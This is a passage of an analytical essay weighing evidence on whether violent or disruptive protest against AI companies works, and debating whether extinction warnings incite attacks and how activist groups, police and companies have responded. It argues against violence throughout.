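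They say this is because many people who would never take up arms will join a peaceful campaign, and because soldiers and officials are readier to change sides when nobody is trying to kill them. In East Timor, for example, the Indonesian army had crushed most of the armed resistance by 1980. Activists later turned to protest, and in 1991 a British film-maker recorded Indonesian troops shooting at a funeral procession. The film caused outrage abroad, and the next year the US Congress cut off funds for training the Indonesian army. In 1999 almost 80% of voters chose independence.

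The study is better evidence of a difference in success rates than of what causes it. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, the odds of full success rather than failure were about six times as high for the nonviolent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth had expected crackdowns to backfire and help nonviolent campaigns, and nonviolent methods to cause more defections among soldiers and police, but they found no significant effect in either case. They acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation.

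Stephan and Chenoweth also chose the two kinds of campaign differently. The nonviolent ones came from books and articles about nonviolent conflict, which tend to cover large, mature movements, so a protest that the police crushed in its first week is probably missing. They call this the study's major limitation, and they asked experts to suggest failures they had overlooked. But a few omissions could not explain the gap. About 56 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns in the data set succeeded. That success rate would fall to 26% only if the researchers had missed about 110 failures, more than all the nonviolent campaigns they found. Many failed armed groups are missing too, because the main source for the violent campaigns was a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths.

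The way campaigns were labelled is a more serious problem. Stephan and Chenoweth called a campaign nonviolent if it was mostly so, and they included East Timor's resistance, which kept an armed wing throughout. The 53% success rate therefore covers some campaigns that involved a fair amount of stone-throwing. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied dictatorships and found that riots by unarmed crowds were associated with later political liberalisation.

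Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In "The Future of Nonviolent Resistance" (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. Chenoweth's suggested reasons included smaller crowds, too much reliance on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, and governments that had learned how to respond. Violent revolutions did even worse over the same period, with about 8% succeeding. Peaceful campaigners can no longer expect to win half the time, but these figures don't suggest that violence would work better.

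An attack on an AI executive would be closer to terrorism than to civil war, and terrorism has a worse record. In "Why Terrorism Does Not Work" (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as terrorist organisations. They had 42 policy goals and achieved three, or 7%. Groups that attacked civilians more often than soldiers achieved none. Abrahms thinks people infer what a group wants from what it does, so when it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy them and that concessions would be pointless.

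With only 42 goals in the sample, the true success rate could be nearly 20%. The estimate may also be too low because the State Department's list is unlikely to include a group that has already won and taken power. But even 20% would be low, and most of these groups had far more members, money and time than anyone who has threatened an AI company.

### How do voters react to violence?

Omar Wasow's "Agenda Seeding" (2020), the best-known study of violence and elections, examines Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s. Wasow found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Newspapers and politicians focused more on civil rights after nonviolent protests, especially those that the police or vigilantes attacked, and more on crime and disorder after violent ones.

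Wasow used rainfall to estimate how violence affected the 1968 election. Riots broke out in more than 100 cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April, but there was less rioting where it rained. Since rainfall is unrelated to politics, he could compare wet and dry places almost as if the riots had been assigned at random. He estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. Richard Nixon won the popular vote by less than a percentage point, so even a shift near the bottom of that range could have decided the election.

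This method works only if April rain affected the November vote solely through the riots, which nobody can prove, and the estimate has a wide margin of error. Another riot seems to have had the opposite effect. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared votes on ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which began when a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten a Black motorist, Rodney King. Local voters became more willing to fund public schools, partly because the riot mobilised both Black and white residents. Both studies could be right, because people who live near a riot may know what provoked it, while voters elsewhere may see only burning shops on television.

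Street fighting in Barcelona in 2016 quickly reduced support for 15-M, a Spanish movement against austerity. The fighting broke out during a survey about the movement, so Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019) could compare people interviewed before and after it began. They found that support fell by 12 percentage points. The drop came from people outside the movement's core supporters, including those a growing movement most needs to win over.

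Laboratory experiments show less harm. Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined the results of experiments in which people read about violent or nonviolent protests, some real and some invented, and then said how they felt about the cause. Nonviolent protest raised support by 0.25 standard deviations, a modest effect that would move an average person from the 50th to about the 60th percentile of support. Violent protest changed support by −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so it might have done slight harm, slight good or nothing at all. These figures suggest that a movement that uses violence mainly misses out on the support a peaceful protest would have won. But reading about strangers in a laboratory is very different from hearing that someone has firebombed a house in your own city.

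### Does disruption without violence cost support?

Most illegal protest about AI, such as Stop AI's blockades, has been disruptive rather than violent. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, which it defines as acts that observers see as harmful, highly disruptive or both. The participants, 3,399 in total according to Psyciencia, read about activists for causes that ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion, and some of the activists blocked highways or vandalised property. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also supported its central cause less. They tended to see the acts as immoral and then to identify less with the people who committed them.

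The dilemma in the title is that the same tactics can attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments leave out this benefit because every participant has to read about a protest. In real life, millions may hear about a blockade while few hear about a quiet march, so the blockade might persuade more people in total even if it persuades a smaller share of its audience.

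This objection holds only if hearing about a blockade is better for the cause than hearing nothing. If a march persuades 2% of 100,000 people, it gains 2,000 supporters, and a blockade that persuades 1% of a million gains 10,000. But if the blockade puts off 1% of the million, its larger audience makes the loss worse. A preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, compares extreme protests with a control condition. Reading about acts such as blocking public transport reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme acts caused larger reductions.

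Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes how a team led by Nylund asked 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults about climate protests. Some read about a peaceful rally, others about activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The disruptive protests could alienate people from the activists, but the team found no evidence that they reduced support for the climate movement or for climate action. Samples of this size can easily miss a small drop in support, so the result doesn't clearly contradict the preprint.

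*The Activist's Dilemma* has limits, which its researchers acknowledge. They think the public sometimes sees extreme action as justified and that some activists want to express outrage rather than win support, according to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020). Martijn van Zomeren, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the findings await research "in other cultural and political contexts".

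### Can radicals help moderates?

A radical group might lose support itself but still increase support for its moderate allies. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's radicals bring to its moderates. Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term, studied donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and found that white donors gave more to the moderate groups as radical ones became prominent. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication that favours radical tactics, cites his work as evidence that radicals help. But civil rights was becoming a bigger national issue throughout those years, which could have increased both radicalism and donations.

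Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how radical groups affect support for moderate ones in two experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The first group's tactics and goals varied at random, while the description of the second, a moderate group, stayed the same. In the animal rights experiment, the first group either held marches or used tactics such as blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with animal blood. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

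When one group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more. But in the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times the moderate group's gain. Support for the wider cause did not change.

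Radical goals had almost no effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Radical tactics seemed to help the moderates less when the group using them also had radical goals. In the animal rights experiment, such tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the group had moderate goals, but by only 0.05 when its goals were radical. The difference could be due to chance, but it matters for AI because Stop AI combines blockades with a demand for a permanent ban.

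Simpson and colleagues point out that the design may exaggerate the effect. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which makes the contrast obvious. People who heard about the groups months apart might instead extend their dislike of the radicals to the moderates.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments, one with 485 people about a British campaign over sustainable food at a university and one with 455 people about an American campaign against fracking. A radical flank made the moderates more popular in the first experiment, but only made the radicals less popular in the second. The preprint on climate protest found no benefit to a moderate group. Small samples may explain part of this variation. Detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 800 people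 in each group, and neither of Dasch's experiments had that many in total.

### What happened to support for Friends of the Earth?

The most-cited evidence from a real protest concerns Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, and Friends of the Earth, a much older and milder one. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and disrupted traffic for a week. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, surveyed the same 1,415 people shortly before and after. Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported in *Nature Sustainability* (2024) that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

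The rise in support was small, and the group's own write-up gives two versions of it. In one, the share of people who support Friends of the Earth grew from 50.3% to 52.9%. In the other, support for its goals grew from 50.4% to 53.7%. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites the larger increase and equates it to about two million people. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the answer.

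Not all of the increase was due to the protest. Social Change Lab accepts that COP27, a United Nations climate summit held at the same time, probably raised support for climate policies and may have helped Friends of the Earth too. The link between awareness and support is meant to isolate the effect of Just Stop Oil. On average, awareness rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. If both figures use the scale's own units, the protest accounts for a rise of about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06 recorded.

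Even this assumes that awareness of the protest caused the change. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have learned more about Just Stop Oil and might have warmed to Friends of the Earth for other reasons. The survey also asked about both groups together, which invites respondents to compare them, as the experiments did.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, though this could easily be chance. There were also signs of polarisation, with people who already disliked moderate climate groups becoming a little more hostile to climate policy. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports earlier polling on the group's oil-depot protests, which found no fall in support. However, the last survey took place within three weeks of the first protest, so it would have missed a slower backlash.

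### What did three years of disruption achieve?

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests because the British government had met its demand to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) used newspaper articles and opinion surveys to examine the whole campaign. They conclude that it was "neither effective nor counterproductive" in its effect on public opinion and party policy.

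Just Stop Oil attracted attention. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least 100 times as big as any Just Stop Oil protest, but newspapers wrote more about Just Stop Oil that month. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 of the 250 could say roughly what it wanted. Many articles dealt with the disruption itself, and only about 14% mentioned oil and gas licences. As the campaign went on, reporters quoted the activists less and the people they had inconvenienced more.

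Newspaper coverage of oil and gas licences rose and fell with coverage of Just Stop Oil, which suggests that the group helped put the issue on the agenda. Such attention isn't always an advantage, and the Conservative government used the group's unpopularity to defend new licences. In July 2023 a poll found that 42% of people thought issuing them was right and 27% thought it wrong. By February 2025 opinion had moved back towards a ban. Berglund and colleagues think government arguments about energy security caused the temporary shift, since few people knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for. They consider it impossible to say whether any party would have taken a different position without the protests.

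Only 16% of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, and ministers cited the group when they gave the police and courts more power over protesters. In 2023, 29% of people supported prison for nonviolent but disruptive protest in general. But when a 2024 survey asked about Just Stop Oil activists, some of whom had received prison sentences of four or five years, a majority approved of the sentences. The group's unpopularity may therefore have made protest harder for others.

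### Does a movement need a radical flank?

In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, argues that decades of peaceful protest have failed to stop investment in fossil fuels and that the climate movement needs a flank willing to destroy property. He rules out violence against people. Malm thinks climate campaigners have learned the wrong lesson from history, because several movements remembered as peaceful had militant wings. Suffragettes smashed windows and set buildings on fire, the African National Congress had an armed wing, and American politicians negotiated with Martin Luther King partly because they feared more militant activists.

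The opinion experiments don't refute Malm's argument, because he expects a radical flank to put pressure on governments and investors whether or not the public likes it. A minister who despises the radicals may still think the moderates are worth talking to.

Malm's examples show that movements with militant wings have won, but not that they won because of those wings. The suffragettes suspended their militant campaign when war broke out in 1914 and had not resumed it when Parliament gave some women the vote in 1918. Historians still disagree about whether the earlier militancy helped. If Wasow is right, the American riots of 1968 helped elect a president who had campaigned on law and order, a result that Malm's theory would not predict.

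Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) looked systematically for the effect in the 106 nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth's data. Campaigns that ran alongside an armed struggle were no more likely to succeed than those that didn't. Armed struggle also seemed to reduce participation in the peaceful campaign, and high participation is a strong predictor of success. The armed groups were guerrillas rather than saboteurs who avoid hurting anyone, so the study is only indirect evidence about the kind of flank Malm wants.

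Malm's argument is even weaker when applied to AI. A radical flank needs a large body of moderates who can benefit from it. The climate movement he writes about has brought millions of people onto the streets, whereas the movement against superintelligence has a few small organisations.

### Could the research be biased?

Some people who think violence works suspect that academics who found evidence for this wouldn't say so. Few scholars would enjoy announcing such a result, and a journal might hesitate to print it. The worry is reasonable for small experiments, which are easy to leave unpublished. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, reduces the problem. Three of the six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma* were preregistered, as were the larger of Simpson's two and the survey about the M25 protest. Scholars have also published uncomfortable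 findings about riots in Los Angeles and in dictatorships, so there can't be a complete taboo.

Reverse causation is harder to deal with. A movement may take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed or because the government shoots protesters. Violent campaigns would then fail more often because they faced harder opponents. Stephan and Chenoweth partly answer this by comparing campaigns that all faced violent crackdowns, but they code a few beatings the same way as a massacre. Reverse causation can also make radicals look useful. If radicals turn to extreme tactics because a moderate rival is attracting all the support, a historian may credit the radicals with the rival's success.

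A third suspicion is that violent movements that win can shape how they are remembered, by intimidating critics or persuading later generations to call their violence a war of independence. Americans, for example, don't usually think of George Washington as the leader of a violent flank. This could distort any study that relies on a movement's reputation, including Abrahms's use of a government list. It is less of a problem for Stephan and Chenoweth, who count successful armed revolutions among their violent campaigns and still find a success rate of 26%.

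Some of the supposed successes were also not successes. The Weather Underground, which bombed American government buildings in the 1970s, failed in its goal of overthrowing the US government. People sometimes mention that former members went on to good university jobs, but this doesn't show that the group's tactics helped its cause.

Because of these problems, nobody should treat 53% and 26% as the odds of success for a campaign choosing its tactics today, but none of the problems is large enough to make the evidence favor violence.

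### Does any of this apply to AI?

Members of Stop AI liked to cite the book that Chenoweth and Stephan based on their research. But a campaign to bring down a dictator is very different from one for a treaty on technology. The researchers left out the American civil rights movement because it didn't seek to change a regime or free a territory. Chenoweth is known for a rule of thumb that no government had survived a campaign in which 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, though Chenoweth has since acknowledged exceptions. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people, while Stop AI has had around 20 members and volunteers.

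A crowd has to bring down a dictator only once, but several governments would have to agree to a treaty on superintelligence and then keep enforcing it for decades. In that time, a government that signed out of fear could leave when the fear passed.

These differences mostly make violence look worse. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, each extra point on a 21-point scale of democracy raised a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by 23% and a violent campaign's by only 7%. Most leading AI companies are in democracies. Stephan and Chenoweth also argue that soldiers are less likely to defect to a violent campaign, and the same may be true of AI company employees. Engineers can leave, speak to journalists or refuse a project, and they are less likely to do so for a movement they think might hurt them.

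There seems to be no published survey or experiment on how protests about AI affect public opinion. The closest thing is a catalogue of cases, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which records that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause did not produce one but encouraged debate about regulation. The clearest victories it lists involved people with direct leverage over the decision. After thousands of its employees objected, Google said in 2018 that it would not renew a military AI contract, and it published principles against designing AI for weapons. In October 2024, after public pressure, the elected aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from the permitted uses of land, which ended a planned project.

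Neither case involved sabotage or threats, but they can't show what would have happened with other tactics. Victories over companies can also be temporary, as when Google dropped its promise about weapons in 2025.

Disruption may do more to raise awareness of AI risk than the climate results suggest. Nearly everyone in Britain already knew about climate change, so Just Stop Oil had few people left to inform. Far fewer people have thought about extinction from AI, and a blockade might be the first they hear of it. But it would also shape their first impression, and if they remember as little as the people who had heard of Just Stop Oil, they will know about the blockade but not the reason for it.

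The radical flank effect may also be weaker for AI. Social Change Lab thinks it probably works best in large movements where people can easily tell radicals from moderates. Simpson and colleagues warn that it could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two are one group. Critics of the AI safety movement already make that argument. The names Stop AI and PauseAI are also easy to confuse, and people who can't remember which group blocks doors have no reason to prefer the other.

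## Do warnings of extinction lead to violence, and what can movements do?

Critics who see the peaceful groups and the violent few as one movement often also say that the groups' warnings cause the violence. Two days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney who charged the suspect, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

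Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences, as Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*. He accused doomers of having a dark view of humanity, but also criticised people who promise that everyone will soon live by the beach and paint watercolours. Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House, drew attention to the use of the word "traitor", according to *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.

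Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who thinks apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people, makes the most detailed accusation. She pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI. Weiss-Blatt says the film also shows Elmore urging activists to understand how little time may be left. She counts OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 among the warning signs, and asks how long the people "fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility.

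Her argument doesn't depend on anyone having called for violence, or on the belief in extinction justifying it. Someone who tells millions of people that they will soon die will reach a few who are ill, isolated or desperate for a purpose, and can foresee that one of them might act violently. A sentence condemning violence may never reach that person, or may seem trivial next to the end of the world. The movement's leaders did condemn violence both before and after April 2026, but that isn't enough to answer her argument.

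The accusation that warnings of extinction lead to violence combines three questions: whether the warning is true, whether its wording makes violence more likely, and who is responsible if somebody attacks. A warning could be true but recklessly worded, and even careful wording could frighten a listener into violence.

### Should people stop giving the warning?

Some critics object to the warning itself. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Shoshana Weissmann wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to violence and that "It has to stop." He complains that she gives no reason to think the idea false. If it is true, silence would be disastrous, because voters and legislators can't deal with a danger that nobody is allowed to describe to them. Even someone who thinks it is probably false should want its supporters to state it openly, so that others can point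 out its errors.

AI companies' leaders have also warned of the danger. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2014, "We are summoning the demon." The next year, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "Humanity needs to wake up." Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* argues that such warnings were partly a sales tactic and that the same executives now want everyone to calm down.

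On the day of the attack, Altman wrote that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but also that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, struggles to see what de-escalation could mean while company heads still expect very powerful AI within a few years.

This makes it hard for the companies to blame only the activists, but it doesn't show that the warnings are harmless. If frightening people about AI leads to violence, it can do so no matter who frightens them. Critics can also point to a difference in tone: executives usually describe a risk they are trying to manage, while some activists describe near-certain death and name the people they hold responsible. That distinction is weaker for Altman's 2015 statement, which was about as stark as anything on a protester's sign.

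Some of OpenAI's technical staff publicly disagreed with Lehane, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. One of them, Wolfe, agreed that the violence was unjustified and thought a few bad actors might have encouraged it. But Wolfe said it was bad for public debate to lump all of AI's critics together as doomers and suggest they shouldn't express their concerns.

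### Which words does Mowshowitz want activists to drop?

Mowshowitz defends the warning but concedes that some people who give it need to change how they talk. He thinks nearly all the prominent people have behaved well, with rare exceptions who are "at least flirting with the line". He asks everyone to stop calling AI developers evil or murderers, even if they believe it is true. He also objects to saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, or that violence is the inevitable result of failing to stop them. He adds that constantly abusing opponents persuades neither them nor most onlookers.

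He would still allow plain statements about danger. In his view, people who believe a superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, and they may give a probability or call the most advanced systems weapons of mass destruction. He describes such statements as "Not moral blame. Cause and effect."

The distinction makes sense because the word "murderer" gives a frightened listener someone to blame as well as a danger. A claim about what a superintelligence would do leaves open that its builders are mistaken and could change their minds. Sam Kirchner's demand that courts try AI developers for attempted murder would break Mowshowitz's rule, even though Kirchner was asking for a lawful trial.

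Dropping insults against a company's managers may reduce listeners' anger without doing much about their fear. A listener who believes that the company is about to kill his children can condemn its managers without being prompted. Dropping the insults is still worthwhile, because the public can learn just as much about the danger from the statement "this product would probably kill everyone."

Mowshowitz applies the same standard to the other side and to politicians. He cites Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who said an investor had called for violence against him.

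### Does alarming language make violence more likely?

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction can lead to violence. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, writes that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and become more willing to support extreme acts. She cites the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to create urgency and justify brutality, and white supremacists who try to hasten the collapse of society. She wants company leaders to be open about risks but to speak from facts rather than fear.

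In a 2022 poll she cites, nearly 40% of Americans, or about 100 million adults, said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone, so the connection must be weak for most people. The Islamic State also told its followers to kill, whereas the leaders of the AI safety movement tell theirs not to. Her examples may therefore show what happens when a group combines apocalyptic belief with orders to fight, and provide little evidence about the effect of the belief alone.

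Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group with roots in the online rationalist community, where concern about AI is common. She says its leader, Ziz LaSota, came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it, and reports link the group to six deaths. But the dead include a landlord and a border patrol agent, and nobody has shown that any of the killings was meant to stop AI. Abrams also attributes the attack on Altman's home to the suspect's fear of extinction. No court has found that this was his motive, and his lawyers' account of a mental health crisis complicates her explanation.

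In "Fueling the Fire" (2014), the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found experimentally that mildly violent metaphors, such as a politician's promise to fight for the future, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This fits Weiss-Blatt's view that a message can be harmless to most listeners and dangerous to a few. But Kalmoe measured opinions, and most people who tell a pollster that violence is acceptable will never commit any. The metaphors he tested were also about fighting, which a forecast of extinction need not mention.

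Researchers can't run a similar experiment on attacks, so they must study people who have already carried one out. If many attackers turn out to have read frightening forecasts, the forecasts may have radicalised them, or people who were already desperate may have gone looking for others who shared their fears. Mowshowitz says nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric influenced the man accused of attacking Altman's home and how far he was drawn to its forum. Even a detailed biography may not settle this, because he could have found another cause if he had never heard of superintelligence.

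Attacks are also too rare for anyone to tell whether a change of language has reduced them. Suppose calmer language cut the average from one attack a year to one every two years. The chance of a year without attacks would rise from 37% to 61%. A year without attacks after the change would therefore be weak evidence that the calmer language had helped.

Some of the danger may have little to do with AI. Mowshowitz points out that threats against public figures in both American parties have increased, which fear of superintelligence doesn't explain. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the reporters that he has tracked growing tolerance of violence against officials and corporations. But polls may exaggerate this tolerance. Sean Westwood and colleagues (2022) found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated estimates of how many Americans support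 political violence.

Warnings of extinction plausibly raise the risk slightly that a vulnerable person becomes violent, but nobody has measured by how much. This is a reason to word the warnings carefully, but it doesn't come close to justifying a demand for silence about a danger that might be real.

### Who is responsible for an attack?

American law gives the critics little support. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. Predicting that AI will kill everyone and asking for a treaty falls far short of that standard.

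Moral responsibility is broader. Some commentators use "stochastic terrorism" to mean public speech that makes an attack by an unknown listener more likely without calling for one. A commentator known as Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, rejects the idea because no evidence could disprove it, and because both American parties have used it to blame opponents for crimes those opponents had nothing to do with. He contrasts it with real incitement, where a speaker's hint amounts to an order.

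He is right that the phrase is easy to abuse, but speakers can still be careless. Suppose a health official warns of a deadly epidemic, and a frightened man attacks a laboratory worker. Most people would blame only the attacker if the official had described the disease accurately. But if the official had also called the laboratory's staff child killers, most would blame the official a little too, though the attacker would still be responsible.

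Mowshowitz takes a similar view of PauseAI. He thinks an organisation isn't responsible for everyone who has posted on its open forum, repeated its slogans or shared its policies, but that activists who hear violent people echoing their words should carefully examine their own language.

Agustín Covarrubias is a co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He thinks it is wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack, but he also says that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action. He concludes that preventing radicalisation must be "an active, ongoing effort". A movement can accept this duty without admitting that it caused any violence.

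### How have the groups' own rules worked?

The main test of PauseAI's ban on illegal acts came when Elmore expelled the two men who later founded Stop AI. The ban protected PauseAI, which could truthfully say it had no part in Stop AI's later blockades, but it didn't prevent the blockades because PauseAI didn't control the new group's tactics.

Elmore told Goldman that her organisation also vets volunteers and tightly controls its message. The man accused of attacking Altman's home was never involved enough for these controls to apply to him, since he used a Discord server that anyone could join. In December 2025 an account linked to him posted that time was running out and people should act. Many campaigners write something similar before a petition drive, so moderators who banned everyone who sounded urgent would ban them too.

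Stop AI's nonviolence policy faced a much harder test in November 2025, because the person who had reportedly abandoned nonviolence was one of the group's founders. Even so, his colleagues expelled him and raised the alarm. The companies could protect their staff because activists were willing to talk to them.

Expelling a troubled member can cut him off from the people most likely to notice if he gets worse. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. A group can take away someone's role and access to money while asking a trusted friend to stay in touch, if that is safe for the friend. Expulsion also doesn't stop the public from associating a founder with the group. After the April attack, Mowshowitz criticised a statement by "StopAI's Guido Reichstadter", though Stop AI says it had removed him months earlier.

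Moreno-Gama asked on Stop AI's forum about its rule on violent talk. The rule kept such talk off the forum, but he stopped posting before anyone learned why he had asked.

That may have been a missed chance, though that's easy to say in hindsight. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists in "Bombing Alone" (2014). In 64% of the cases, the person had told friends or relatives that he intended to act. So when a newcomer asks an odd question about violence, a moderator might do better to state the rule and then ask privately what is going on. Forums also need to tell members whom to contact if a friend starts talking about an attack, and which threats to report straight to the police.

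Both groups also offer frightened people something peaceful to do. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said after the attack that the group exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path" to act on their concerns. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI made a similar case for nonviolent organising. If the charges against Moreno-Gama are true, these peaceful options did not stop him, even though he had found both groups. Nobody can tell how often they do prevent violence, because the failures are reported in the news but no statistics count the people who calm down after joining a letter-writing campaign.

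Mowshowitz dislikes how PauseAI presents this offer. Its statement on the attack said the world needs a thriving pause movement precisely to avoid such extreme situations. He thinks such talk risks inflaming matters for little benefit. It could also sound like a threat that more attacks will follow if the movement fails. PauseAI could avoid this by telling its members what they can do and leaving the attack out of its pitch to everyone else.

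### How have police and companies responded?

Police have real threats to investigate. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a group at Princeton that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which people threatened or harassed local officials over AI policy or data centres. But Abrams wrote in June 2026 that recent reporting showed law enforcement had begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential national security threat. She thinks officers should focus narrowly on signs of violent intent and leave the public's complaints to policymakers.

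One of her examples shows how easily the category can expand. The FBI said it had disrupted a plot to attack a cage-fighting event at the White House. According to an affidavit, a suspect had been in contact with a group whose grievances included data centres using up a community's water. Millions of peaceful people share that concern, so it is almost no help in identifying dangerous people.

Companies have also expanded their security. In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, published in September 2026, Boguslaw (2026) accused Anthropic of taking a "pre-crime" approach to its opponents. His evidence includes a podcast in which the company's security managers said that a contractor, Samdesk, had told them an hour in advance that a protest had moved to an earlier time, which let an executive avoid it. One manager said he wanted threat management to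 become predictive and preventative. Boguslaw also found an Anthropic job advertisement for an intelligence specialist to track and investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism".

Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment, but it responded after publication. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic nella bufera*, the company denied building a predictive system to surveil activists, or ever saying that it was. It described the work as ordinary physical security and said activism was one of many kinds of risk that such a team watches to protect employees.

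The published evidence supports part of each account. Any large company would want to know if a crowd was gathering near its staff, especially after a scare like the one in Anthropic's lobby in April. But an advertisement that lists activism alongside terrorism gives peaceful critics good reason to worry. However, Boguslaw doesn't identify a peaceful protester whom Anthropic reported to the police.

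He describes one case in detail. A man told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported the man to the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing company policy. The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and the police did not arrest him.

Most people would want the company to report such a message. Withholding the text is harder to defend, because officers could not judge for themselves whether he meant it. In Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, the law professor Eric Goldman has some sympathy for the company, which could face serious liability if it kept quiet and someone died. He expects the pressure to report innocent people to grow as AI companies become more hated.

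Attackers are so rare that they are difficult to predict, just as they are difficult to study. Suppose 10,000 people post angrily about a company and two of them would attack it. A process that caught both and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms. With two attackers among about 102 people flagged, a quiet second look at each person may be justified, but not a visit from armed police.

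Surveillance can also discourage the most useful warnings. Stop AI's members came forward about Kirchner because they knew him, unlike the contractors scanning social media. Activists who think a company keeps files on them will be slower to call its security desk about a friend.

### Would closing lawful channels make violence more likely?

Abrams argues that when governments ignore the public, some people come to see violence as the only answer. She draws on Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who describes an "accountability gap" in which nobody clearly answers for the harms AI causes. Mauro Lubrano offers the Luddites as a precedent. He told Goldman that these English textile workers didn't oppose technology in general, and that they turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about how employers were introducing it.

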